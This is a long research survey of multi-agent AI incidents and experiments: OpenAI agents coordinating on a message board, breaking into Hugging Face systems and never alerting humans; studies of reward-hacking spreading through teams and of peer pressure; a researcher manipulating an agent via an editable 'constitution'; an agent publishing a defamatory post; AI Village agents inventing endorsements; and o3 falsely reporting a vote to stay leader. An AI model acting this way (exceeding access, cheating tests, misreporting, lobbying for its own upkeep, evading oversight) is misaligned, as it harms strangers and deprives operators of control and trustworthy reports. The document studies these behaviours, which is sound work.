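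The reasons the agents wrote may not have caused their choices. A researcher could test this by restarting an agent from just before it joined, removing its peers' messages, and seeing whether it still joins. Experiments on how cheating spreads use this kind of control, but nobody has done it for the agents in this incident.

### Refusals and a veto

A few agents refused to take part. One saw signs of the attack, judged it malicious and decided to stay out. OpenAI quotes two similar passages, one of which calls the activity "clearly unethical". Another agent could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and held back because of the ethical risk, but it kept using access it shouldn't have had.

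In the clearest case of one agent restraining another, an agent realised that it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use. It wanted to ask politely for access but worried that this might be social engineering, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as unwanted contact with a real person, and the first agent complied: "Clear VETO, do not email."

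The veto worked, but the standard behind it was oddly selective. The agent that issued it had the same name as the one that had found the way into Hugging Face's systems, and apparently considered deceiving a person more serious than breaking into a company's computers. The procedure for asking and vetoing had developed on the board, but the objection to social engineering more likely came from training, since models learn about social engineering from a great deal of text on computer security.

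Wijk and colleagues report no case in which the group expelled a member. Expulsion would have been hard because anyone who found the board could read it and post under any name, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in deleting a message. The agents could still have refused to answer an offender, or agreed to ignore unsigned messages. In the cases the investigators describe, the agents responded to breaches with complaints, warnings and attempts to undo the damage. Agents that disapproved of the group's activities left on their own.

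### Why no agent alerted a human

The investigators searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person about the cheating, the attack or other unauthorised activity. They found that three to six agents, at most about one in 200, considered warning someone, and that none did.

An AI agent that analysed these few cases identified two main reasons why the agents didn't report. Some thought that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no way to do it, and one noted that there was "No user" to notify. These agents didn't look for a way to report, although agents on the board spent days finding ways around other obstacles.

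Some agents posted their concerns on the board instead. One saw a secret key in a log, presumably because of something another agent had done, and called on the others to contain the problem urgently. It behaved like an employee reporting an incident, but its only readers were other agents, many of whom were taking part in the same activity.

OpenAI's staff had received other warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff linked a security alert to agents using the software store as an improvised board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. An agent's report would have helped only if it had reached people who understood its importance.

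### How far the investigation can be trusted

The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they covered and could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from marked exceptions, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI allowed them to print only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, so they paraphrase much of the evidence about agents' motives. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

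The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the main week. Analysing it was harder, and they left most of that work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were analysing, so they may have made the group look better organised than it was. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra didn't believe that the model had deceived the investigators but couldn't confirm that it hadn't, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

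The investigators searched for team structures and coordination but had little time to use the results, so the holds and vetoes are known mainly from individual episodes, which the AI agents had often selected. These episodes show that the rules existed and sometimes changed what an agent did, but not how well they worked in general.

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Shared training may explain why members immediately understood very terse messages and independently invented the same things. Copies could still disagree because each had a different history in its context, as the broken holds and the email veto show.

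Training had also prepared these agents to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. It found that some agents without the tool had learned to use improvised channels during training, and that the training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI had also trained the main model while an earlier board existed. It erased that board on 6 July, so the agents that started again two days later couldn't have read its messages, but they may still have carried over some habits from it in the model's weights.

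Similar behaviour had appeared elsewhere. Simon describes OpenAI agents that made about 17,000 edits to a dormant wiki from May, under more than 3,700 self-chosen names. They used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Simon cautions that the two cases aren't independent, because the agents in both cases came from the same developer.

Experiments with other models support the idea that much of the agents' willingness to communicate came from training or instructions. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, put publicly available models in a simplified copy of the situation, with scripted messages in place of other agents. The models rarely asked the simulated agents for help, but did so much more often when the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that the model had been trained to collaborate. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026),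 a single configuration line listing a shared board was enough to get agents to coordinate on it.

Neither result explains the particular rules that appeared in July. Agents began signing messages after an impersonation, and the teammate with the backup copied what another member had done. Researchers can't rerun the main model to see whether the same rules would develop again, because OpenAI has deactivated it and locked it away. But they could give several large groups of agents running another model the same impossible tasks and a shared board, then check whether each group develops its own version of holds, vetoes and signatures.

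## How agents persuade one another

Recruiters on OpenAI's message board told hesitant agents that they had nothing to lose, and the same agents could see hundreds of others joining in. Because the agents encountered the argument and the example together, the transcripts can't show which one persuaded them. Experiments can test the two separately, and their results suggest that agents copy rule-breaking they have seen much more readily than they accept arguments for it.

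### Three channels of influence

Suppose an agent in a shared file store is deciding whether to overwrite a colleague's file. Other agents can influence it through three channels:

- It sees what others do. The log shows that three agents have overwritten files today.
- It hears an argument. A colleague writes that the file is out of date and nobody will miss it.
- It receives a request that looks like an instruction. A message headed "Maintenance notice" orders all agents to overwrite old files by five o'clock.

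Logs, arguments and orders all reach a language model as text in the same context, but ideally the agent would treat them differently. It would take a log as evidence of what works and what the group tolerates, judge an argument by its reasons, and give weight to an order only if the sender has the authority to give it.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a February 2026 study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents with access to email, chat and files. They argue that a model processes both instructions and data as tokens, small pieces of text, so it can't reliably tell them apart. The harness can mark the operator's lines, and training can teach the model to give them more weight, but this is only a learned tendency, and other text can imitate the marks. The agents' prompts named their owners, but the models had no way to verify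 who was writing.

Models can often distinguish real system messages from imitations, but operators can't rely on them to do so. One researcher in the study tried to get an agent to publish a fake system update containing hidden commands for other agents. The agent decoded the commands and refused. It also refused more than 14 variations on fake configuration tags, replying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority".

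### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the first channel in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions fixed in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The paper counts 20,111 agents, although an agent that played several rounds counts once for each round. A typical trial went like this:

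1. An agent received a programming problem with a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it.
2. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't finish was to write ABORT and explain why.
3. In a team, the agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and all other code as rejected.
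4. The agent submitted its own code. It had cheated if it made the faulty test pass by breaking the rule.

When working alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. The experimenter's wording therefore started much of the cheating that teammates later copied.

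Other models differed widely in how often they cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated (44% without it), as did 86% of GPT-4.1 agents (9% without it) and 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents (17% without it). Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

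Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem that began with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so the influence must have come mostly from the conversation, and an operator could probably remove much of it by starting a new one.

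### Telling influence from similarity

Agents in a group often act alike without influencing each other, as Anthropic's branch names showed. If cheating is concentrated in one team, its members may just be running on the same model or working on a problem that encourages cheating.

Vaid dealt with this by planting the record in most of the experiments. Agents in a comparison ran on the same model and worked on the same problems, usually 14 with six attempts each. Only the record differed, often in a single feature, and the analysis compared the results problem by problem. The agents were equally similar in both conditions, so similarity can't explain why one group cheated more.

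The network experiment more closely resembles a large organisation, but it shows less clearly whether agents copied each other. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, like a committed minority of one in the naming game, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After the first round, though, neighbours had often seen the same third agent's code, so they could behave alike without copying each other.

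Seeing honest teammates fail was enough to lead some agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. Cheating also depended on the problem. In the networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater.

### Approval and a working method

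An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns how to pass the test and that the system let somebody get away with cheating. Vaid's experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna give a rough idea of how much each influences the agent.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with no labels and no sentence about acceptance | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| The same, plus a chat message from the cheater recommending it | 53 of 84 (63%) |
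| The same, but with a warning from an honest agent instead | 18 of 84 (21%) |
| A teammate's cheat with an accepted label and the sentence about acceptance | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Vaid's preferred explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, and agents often gave this as their reason. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". But in the table, cheating rose from 6% to 64% when agents saw code that works, before anyone had approved anything, which suggests that seeing the code mattered even more. The rows come from different experiments, so this comparison is approximate.

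Agents also copied cheats more often when other agents had written them (48 of 84 cases) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). They copied a cheat in all 84 cases when the record attributed it to a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. Much of the copying would therefore have happened without any teammate.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it, and most copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected in the record. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. When an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated.

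The plain label's weak effect is understandable, because correct code also failed the faulty test and was labelled as rejected too. Agents could learn from the label that a submission had failed, but not that cheating was wrong. The audit line was much closer to a sanction, yet two thirds of agents still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting the rejected code from the record would work better, which makes sense if agents mainly copy the method.

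### Majorities and dissenters

Vaid's agents had an explicit rule to break, but psychologists have long studied a simpler kind of influence, in which a person who knows the right answer hears a group give the wrong one. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted experiments on this influence for twelve open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

In the main task, a model saw a coloured square and had to say which of two others, A or B, matched it. The researchers kept only pictures that the model got right every time by itself. They then added N replies from other "participants", all wrong, and measured the probability that the model would give the wrong letter. They call this probability conformity:

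conformity(N) = p_wrong(N)

With most models, the error rate kept rising as the number of wrong replies from others grew, in some cases until the model almost always gave the wrong answer. People's error rate usually levels off at 30% to 40% after three or four wrong replies. A few of the larger models levelled off too.

Conformity fell markedly even when only one reply in five was correct, and it nearly disappeared when the replies were evenly split between correct and incorrect. An honest agent that speaks up may therefore protect others even when it is far outnumbered.

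Repetition alone can't fully explain why the models conformed. A model that reads "B" ten times may just be more likely to write "B", and the results for dissent also fit that explanation. But the same replies had more effect when they came from "scientists" or "judges" than from "kids" or "chatbots". They also had more effect when the prompt put the model and the other participants in the same arbitrary group, or said that the others would see the model's answer. Since "chatbots" had so little influence, agents that know their peers are agents might conform less than the main results suggest.

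Larger models conformed less on easy pictures but still gave way on pictures that were hard for them. Across all the models, the difficulty of the picture predicted conformity, but the model's confidence in the right answer didn't. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Aiello, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven open models on three language tasks. After a single exchange with a peer that disagreed, models often dropped their first answer. Neither size nor certainty reliably predicted which model would give way, and small models could get much larger ones to change their answers. The listener's susceptibility mattered more than the speaker's persuasiveness, so an operator learns little from testing how persuasive each model is on its own.

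Bellina and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer, which left the models no room to reason first. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) instead used conversations in groups where 80% of the agents privately opposed an idea but could see others appearing to support it. To check whether the prompt caused the conformity, the researchers removed two parts of it separately across eight models. Removing a statement that the others seemed supportive lowered conformity by 3.2 percentage points on average, and removing the goal of fitting in lowered it by about 14. When both were removed, agents still conformed after watching the conversation.

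When asked in private afterwards, the agents underestimated the opposition by 14 to 38 points. Bicchieri argues that a norm depends on what members expect of each other. Agents could therefore maintain a norm that most of them would privately reject, because each misjudges what the others think. An operator who reads only the group chat would also underestimate the opposition.

### Arguments for breaking a rule

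Arguments were less persuasive than example in an experiment at the security company Check Point. Laurmaa (2026), in *Peer pressure works on AI agents*, put one agent in a simulated finance team. The agent had to write a report that required a file from a folder its instructions told it not to open, so it could comply only by saying it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read a board with updates from ten scripted teammates.

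| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| No pressure, in the tests of arguments | 33% |
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% |
| Argued that three blocked tickets cost more than a brief look | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return an earlier favour | 17% |
| No reversals, in the main experiment | 44% |
| Eight teammates promised to comply, then said they had opened it | 98% |

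The agent answered the argument about costs by calling the rule "categorical". Teammates who changed their minds without giving reasons or asking for anything were far more persuasive. What the agent knew about its peers' conduct can't fully explain the difference, because the teammates who insisted also claimed that several of them had read the file. A likely reason is that models learn in training to distrust people who press them to break rules, and a plain status update doesn't trigger that distrust. In Vaid's experiments, too, seeing the cheater's code had the same effect with or without the cheater's recommendation.

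Laurmaa tested only one model and tuned the scenario so that the agent began close to undecided, which makes any influence look large. It is also unclear whether teammates who opened the folder without first promising to comply would have had the same effect.

In more than 400 violations, the agent never cited a teammate's behaviour as a reason. Vaid's agents, however, often cited the record, perhaps because an official acceptance is a more respectable excuse than a colleague's lapse. A monitor that searches agents' explanations for signs of peer pressure could miss it completely.

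Arguments may be better at changing what an agent thinks is true than at getting it to do what its instructions forbid. Aiello's models often adopted a peer's answer after seeing it with an explanation, but they were judging language and had no rule to follow. The peers gave the answer and explanation together, so the experiment can't show how much the explanation added.

### Strengthening a belief the agent already has

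*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments over longer conversations. Two copies of the small model Llama-3.1-8B talked for 30 turns. One, the target, played one of 3,309 human characters, each based on a respondent to a US social survey. The other, the influencer, first found a belief that mattered to the character. The target also picked an unimportant belief from a list, such as "mountains are more inspiring than beaches".

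The influencer then tried to make the target more extreme about one of the two beliefs. Every five turns, the target said how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violence or go to war for the belief. In control conversations, the two agents discussed the same belief without any attempt at influence.

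For each measure, the researchers calculated

Δ = (R_U − R_C) − (P_U − P_C)

R stands for conversations about the important belief and P for those about the unimportant one. U marks an attempt at influence and C marks a control. For example, if the important belief is rated 4.8 for importance with the influencer and 4.2 in the control, and the unimportant belief is rated 3.0 and 2.7, then Δ = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so reinforcing the existing belief had the larger effect.

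Both kinds of influence made the targets more extreme, with a positive Δ on all six measures. Two other open models gave similar results. The influencer's tactic mattered less. Every tactic, including flattery, emotional appeals and unverified claims, had a larger effect than the control, but none had the largest effect on every measure.

Related beliefs shifted too, while the unimportant one stayed fairly stable. Seckin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model's beliefs form a connected system. But some of the paired beliefs are nearly the same, so it would be strange if only one had shifted. For example, one pair links the view that satisfying jobs improve well-being with the view that meaningful work is essential for mental health.

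The targets were models playing people, and many of the important beliefs were mild, such as that retirement improves life. A model that generates text saying its character would go to war over such a belief is continuing a role and faces no consequences. Some targets dropped the role and replied that they were neutral AIs without feelings or money, but excluding these answers didn't change the main result. Seckin and colleagues say their study is not about how easily people become radicalised.

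It may still apply to agents whose owners give them a personality file, since they play a role too. Anyone who wanted to steer such an agent could learn from its posts what its character cares about, and agree with it. Nobody has shown that this would change what the agent does with its tools.

### Requests that look like instructions

A request from a higher-ranking agent looks more like an order. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports that agents in lower-status roles were more likely to follow harmful requests in simulated conversations. A peer that only sounds senior might gain some of the same influence.

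Shapira and colleagues describe a slower method. A researcher persuaded Ash, an agent he didn't own, to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the text. He added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and it emailed an agent called Flux to try to get it to do so. The researcher also added a table of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server.

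Ash refused about half the time when reminded of a holiday. The researcher then reworded the rule, sometimes using the refusal as a guide, until Ash complied. Ash also sent another agent, Jarvis, the link to the constitution and explained it, although neither the researcher nor the constitution had told it to. This gave the researcher a possible way to influence Jarvis without contacting it, since the rules would have looked to Jarvis like ones another agent had adopted.

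### Agents that spread caution

Agents can use the same channels to make each other more careful. In Vaid's experiments, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating by two thirds when the cheat had no label. When the message came after the record had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated. An honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect, perhaps because the agents looked there for code rather than advice. When one of six teammates had cheated, two separate warnings reduced the number of cheats from 61 of 80 to 2. In the networks, 12% of agents were cheating three rounds later if the honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% if they said nothing.

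In the study by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Doug warned another agent, Mira, without being prompted. A researcher had asked both agents to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner then reminded them to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and objected, explaining that the researcher had followed the same pattern with both of them. Mira asked their owner whether it should be more like Doug, then announced that it would refuse such requests from the researcher.

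Mira had both an argument and an example, so the case can't show which one persuaded it. The new rule may not have lasted, since Shapira and colleagues found no permanent entry for it in Mira's memory files. They also question whether agents should change each other's safety rules without telling their owners.

Shared caution can rest on poor reasoning. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming that he was their owner and that an impostor controlled his chat account. Both correctly rejected the message, but they checked the claim by asking the chat account, where an impostor would also have answered. They then congratulated each other on reaching the same verdict, and one called it "good redundancy". Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and trusted the same account, so the second verdict added very little to the first.

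## How agents try to influence operators and other outsiders

On OpenAI's message board, one agent dropped a plan to email a stranger after another agent vetoed it. Elsewhere, agents have written to hundreds of people. They can also ask their operators for things, publish on the open web, or go through an institution's procedures, such as a software project's process for accepting contributions. In the best-documented cases, a person set the goal, and the agents probably chose whom to approach and what to write.

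| Case | Who set the goal | Who chose the tactic | One agent or several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post attacking a software maintainer, February 2026 | The owner: fix bugs in scientific software | Probably the agent | One |
| Emails to charities, autumn 2025 | The operators: reduce global poverty | The agents | Several, sharing a chat |
| Emails to games journalists, autumn 2025 | The operators: make a popular puzzle game | The agents | Several, sharing a chat |
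| Thank-you emails to programmers, December 2025 | The operators: do random acts of kindness | The agent | One, though another sent similar notes |
| Email asking a researcher for money, reported in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently one |

### An attack on a software maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in Python. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or closes. Coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions, so the project required every change to involve a human who could show they understood the code.

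In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request meant to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed it, a decision he describes as routine in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The project had reserved the task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent more time writing it up and measuring the possible gain than the change itself would have taken him, so that a new programmer could learn from it.

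The agent replied under the pull request with a link and the line "Judge the code, not the coder", which Willison (2026) reproduces. The link led to a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which claimed that Shambaugh had closed the request because he felt threatened by AI and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal information, and it presented invented details as facts. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

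The attack was partly a sanction against Shambaugh for breaching a standard the agent had asserted, that projects should judge code on its merits alone. It was also an attempt to persuade other readers. The agent had itself broken the project's actual rule, which required a human to be involved.

### Who decided on the attack

The agent's owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh published the owner's statement and the file that set the agent's personality. The owner described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, the program that many owners on Moltbook use, and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The owner had told it to find and fix bugs, open pull requests and blog often about its work.

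The agent asked its owner about comments on its pull requests, but the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported the negative reactions to its post, the owner wrote only "you should act more professional".

The personality file described the agent as "a scientific programming God". It included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not let humans or AI bully it, and one line began "Don't stand down". It also included instructions not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, and none to attack anyone. Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly for being so ordinary, because people who want a model to misbehave usually need much more elaborate prompts.

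The file also invited the agent to edit it. The owner couldn't say when "Don't stand down" and a line about championing free speech were added or changed. The agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on and may have picked up some of its combativeness from other agents, but nobody can check this without older versions of the file.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that its owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is his finding that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours into this period. The posts also appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand.

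This makes a human impostor unlikely, but the owner could have sent the agent a message during those 59 hours. Nobody has verified the owner's account, and the owner has an obvious reason to play down their part. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the owner probably left out a "not". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more cautious than Shambaugh and refers to an "alleged" AI agent.

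The 75% is therefore an informed guess. Researchers could test part of it by giving fresh agents the same file and the same rejection and counting how many publish an attack. Repeating this with OpenClaw's default file would show how much the combative lines mattered. Even if the agent chose the tactic itself, its owner had given it a blog, told it to write often and discouraged it from asking first.

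### How the project and the public responded

Shambaugh replied to the agent under the pull request that such a personal attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how the situation developed. He also held whoever had deployed the agent responsible for its conduct. He explains that he wrote the reply mostly to help future agents that might read the page understand the norms of such projects.

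The agent apologised in the thread and in a new post, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. After the owner came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and the agent's account on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, became inactive.

The attack didn't get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted it from a human either. By June 2026, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* barred bots and agents from commenting or opening issues or pull requests. The guide doesn't mention MJ Rathbun, and the project already required a human, so the attack may not have caused the stricter wording.

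The agent had more success with bystanders. Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full thread. Some of these commenters may simply have disliked the rule, but the pattern suggests that the agent could win over people who read its version first.

### Emails to charities and journalists

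The AI Village shows more clearly how agents act together. In October 2025, its operators asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks whether someone is eligible for benefits, and the Claude agents began emailing charities to promote it. In November, the goal changed to creating a popular daily puzzle game, and the agents wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

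In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. They had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. One charity, Heifer International, replied, and its representatives turned down two of the agents separately. Kozobarich describes a single rejection that was probably automated, and the machine-written timeline published by AI Digest records no replies. None of these accounts mentions a charity that agreed to use the tool.

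The agents nevertheless turned the rejection into an endorsement:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool.
2. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof".
3. Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly. Its memory file now held both the rejection and Sonnet's claim, and it began to repeat the claim.
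4. Over dozens of emails, the claim grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally.

One email that Kozobarich quotes even had Heifer using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

The shared chat explains how Opus 4.1 came to repeat a claim that its own experience contradicted, but it can't explain all the false claims. The emails to journalists typically became inaccurate after five to ten messages, even though no colleague had made a false report first. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials and user numbers. GPT-5 also made up endorsements in its seven emails, while the seven from Gemini 2.5 Pro were accurate.

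Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning and avoids calling the claims lies. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up its user numbers, it noted in its reasoning only that such figures would "demonstrate relevance". The agents seem to have written what a persuasive email usually contains without checking whether it was true, but the claims would still have misled any charity that believed them.

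### Unsolicited thanks and a new rule

On Christmas Day 2025, the Village's goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers and emailed three of them within half an hour, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the Village's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The agent had found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. Another agent, running on GPT-5.2, thanked a non-profit that teaches research computing.

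Pike received an email that was labelled as coming from an AI and asked him for nothing. He responded with a furious public post, adding, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Willison argues that making the agents more accurate wouldn't solve the problem, because only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time.

Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, replied that the operators had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. He conceded that they probably should have done so during the poverty goal. Pike's complaint and the attention it drew led the operators to make a rule they had not made when the agents emailed charities and journalists earlier.

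By June 2026, the agents needed approval before contacting people or posting on websites meant for humans. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that an agent submits the recipient and the text, and the operators approve the message if they expect it to provide substantial value to the recipient. They had noticed that agents often overestimated this value or didn't consider it. Agents don't need approval to answer people who write to them first or to contact AIs outside the Village. The operators rely on the agents to comply, since an agent with a browser could sign up for another email account.

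### What people gave the agents

With cold contact restricted, the agents directed most of their promotion for a 2026 charity fundraiser at other AIs. They raised $510, compared with about $2,000 in 2025, although the newer models were generally more capable (Tekofsky, 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*). Other things had also changed since 2025, when people watching the Village were the main source of donations and could chat with the agents and help them. By 2026, the chat was closed to viewers and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty.

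The totals are therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the agents were. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, a forum post about the first fundraiser, suggests that some donors may have given out of pity. It also reports that the agents' own appeal on the same forum had no upvotes by the end of the experiment.

Curiosity also helped the agents in June 2025, when they tried to get 100 people to come to a park event for a story they had written. About 25 people came. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes seeing a tweet about the event and offering to help, mainly because it sounded interesting. People who help an agent out of curiosity may be much less willing once such requests are common.

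### Messages from unverified agents

Other people have received emails from senders that describe themselves as agents but whose operators are unknown. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, posted in September 2026, reproduces two of them. The first sender, called Tenner, wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It listed what had stopped it, including captchas (tests meant to tell humans from bots), rules about account age, and payment delays.

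Tenner also argued that websites block bots that declare themselves just as they block bots that don't, which rewards concealment. Tenner didn't ask Schneier for anything, but its email comes close to lobbying for a change in the rules, because agents like Tenner would have easier access if website owners accepted the argument.

The second sender had examined sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. Of 257 forums that required an application, eight had hidden or open instructions designed to catch bots. The sender withheld the name of one forum to avoid ruining its trap, and wrote that it hadn't applied to any of the forums. Schneier thinks both emails read like AI writing but accepts that a person might have been behind them.

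Requests can also be more personal. Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, which draws on a New York Times report, describes agents writing to people who study AI consciousness. One offered the researcher Cameron Berg its own perspective for his work. Another asked the Oxford researcher Toby Ord for money to keep it running, and mentioned that Ord had thought about the economics of AI welfare.

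The email to Ord is the clearest case of an agent asking for resources for itself, though it went to a stranger, not the agent's operator. The recipient was well chosen, but that doesn't show who had the idea. An owner who wanted someone else to pay the bills could have told the agent to raise money, or written the email themselves.

In *my bot pen pal*, Jones (2026) describes a reader called Hector who sent thoughtful replies to a science newsletter seconds after each issue went out. Such speed is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show what the sender wants.

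### Appeals to operators

Agents have also contacted their own operators, usually to ask about a task. On Anthropic's shared server, some agents that had reached a truce asked a human to step in. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, Mira asked its owner whether it should be more cautious, like Doug. The Village agents ask for permission to contact people, but only because the operators require it.

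An agent running on OpenAI's o3 went further to keep its position as leader of the Village agents. During preparations for the 2025 event, human viewers urged the agents to hold an election. One agent voted for o3, one voted against and one abstained by accident, and o3 concluded that it should stay on by default. Tekofsky reports that when viewers then asked for the results of a public vote, o3 made up a result in its own favour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3, and o3 then gave up the role.

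This was a false report to humans about the agent's own authority, but the agent may not have been planning to keep power. o3 often filled gaps with invented details and later treated them as real. A second agent with access to the votes was enough to correct the report.

Kozobarich describes a group resisting its operators more directly. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, the group voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the failure had been real, but the agents let their vote stand. One agent recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

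In another case, the agents spent a day looking for a document that they had hallucinated. When the operators told them it didn't exist, they interpreted this as gaslighting. One agent later wrote a history of the Village that presented the episode as a formative moment in which the agents trusted their shared experience over the authorities. In both cases, the agents gave the operators' word less weight than their own records, but did not petition the operators for anything.

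None of these cases shows a community of agents organising to lobby for resources, permissions, changed rules or another agent's removal. The agents worked together on the emails to charities, but the operators had set the goal. On Moltbook, Li couldn't trace any of the themes that made headlines to a clearly autonomous account.

Such lobbying could still have happened without becoming public, since an agent's requests to its owner usually stay private. Even public cases may go unrecorded. In November 2026, Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of agents harassing people. The Village has released more than a year of transcripts, which researchers could search for requests to operators and check whether other agents supported those requests.

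### Whether such attempts could work

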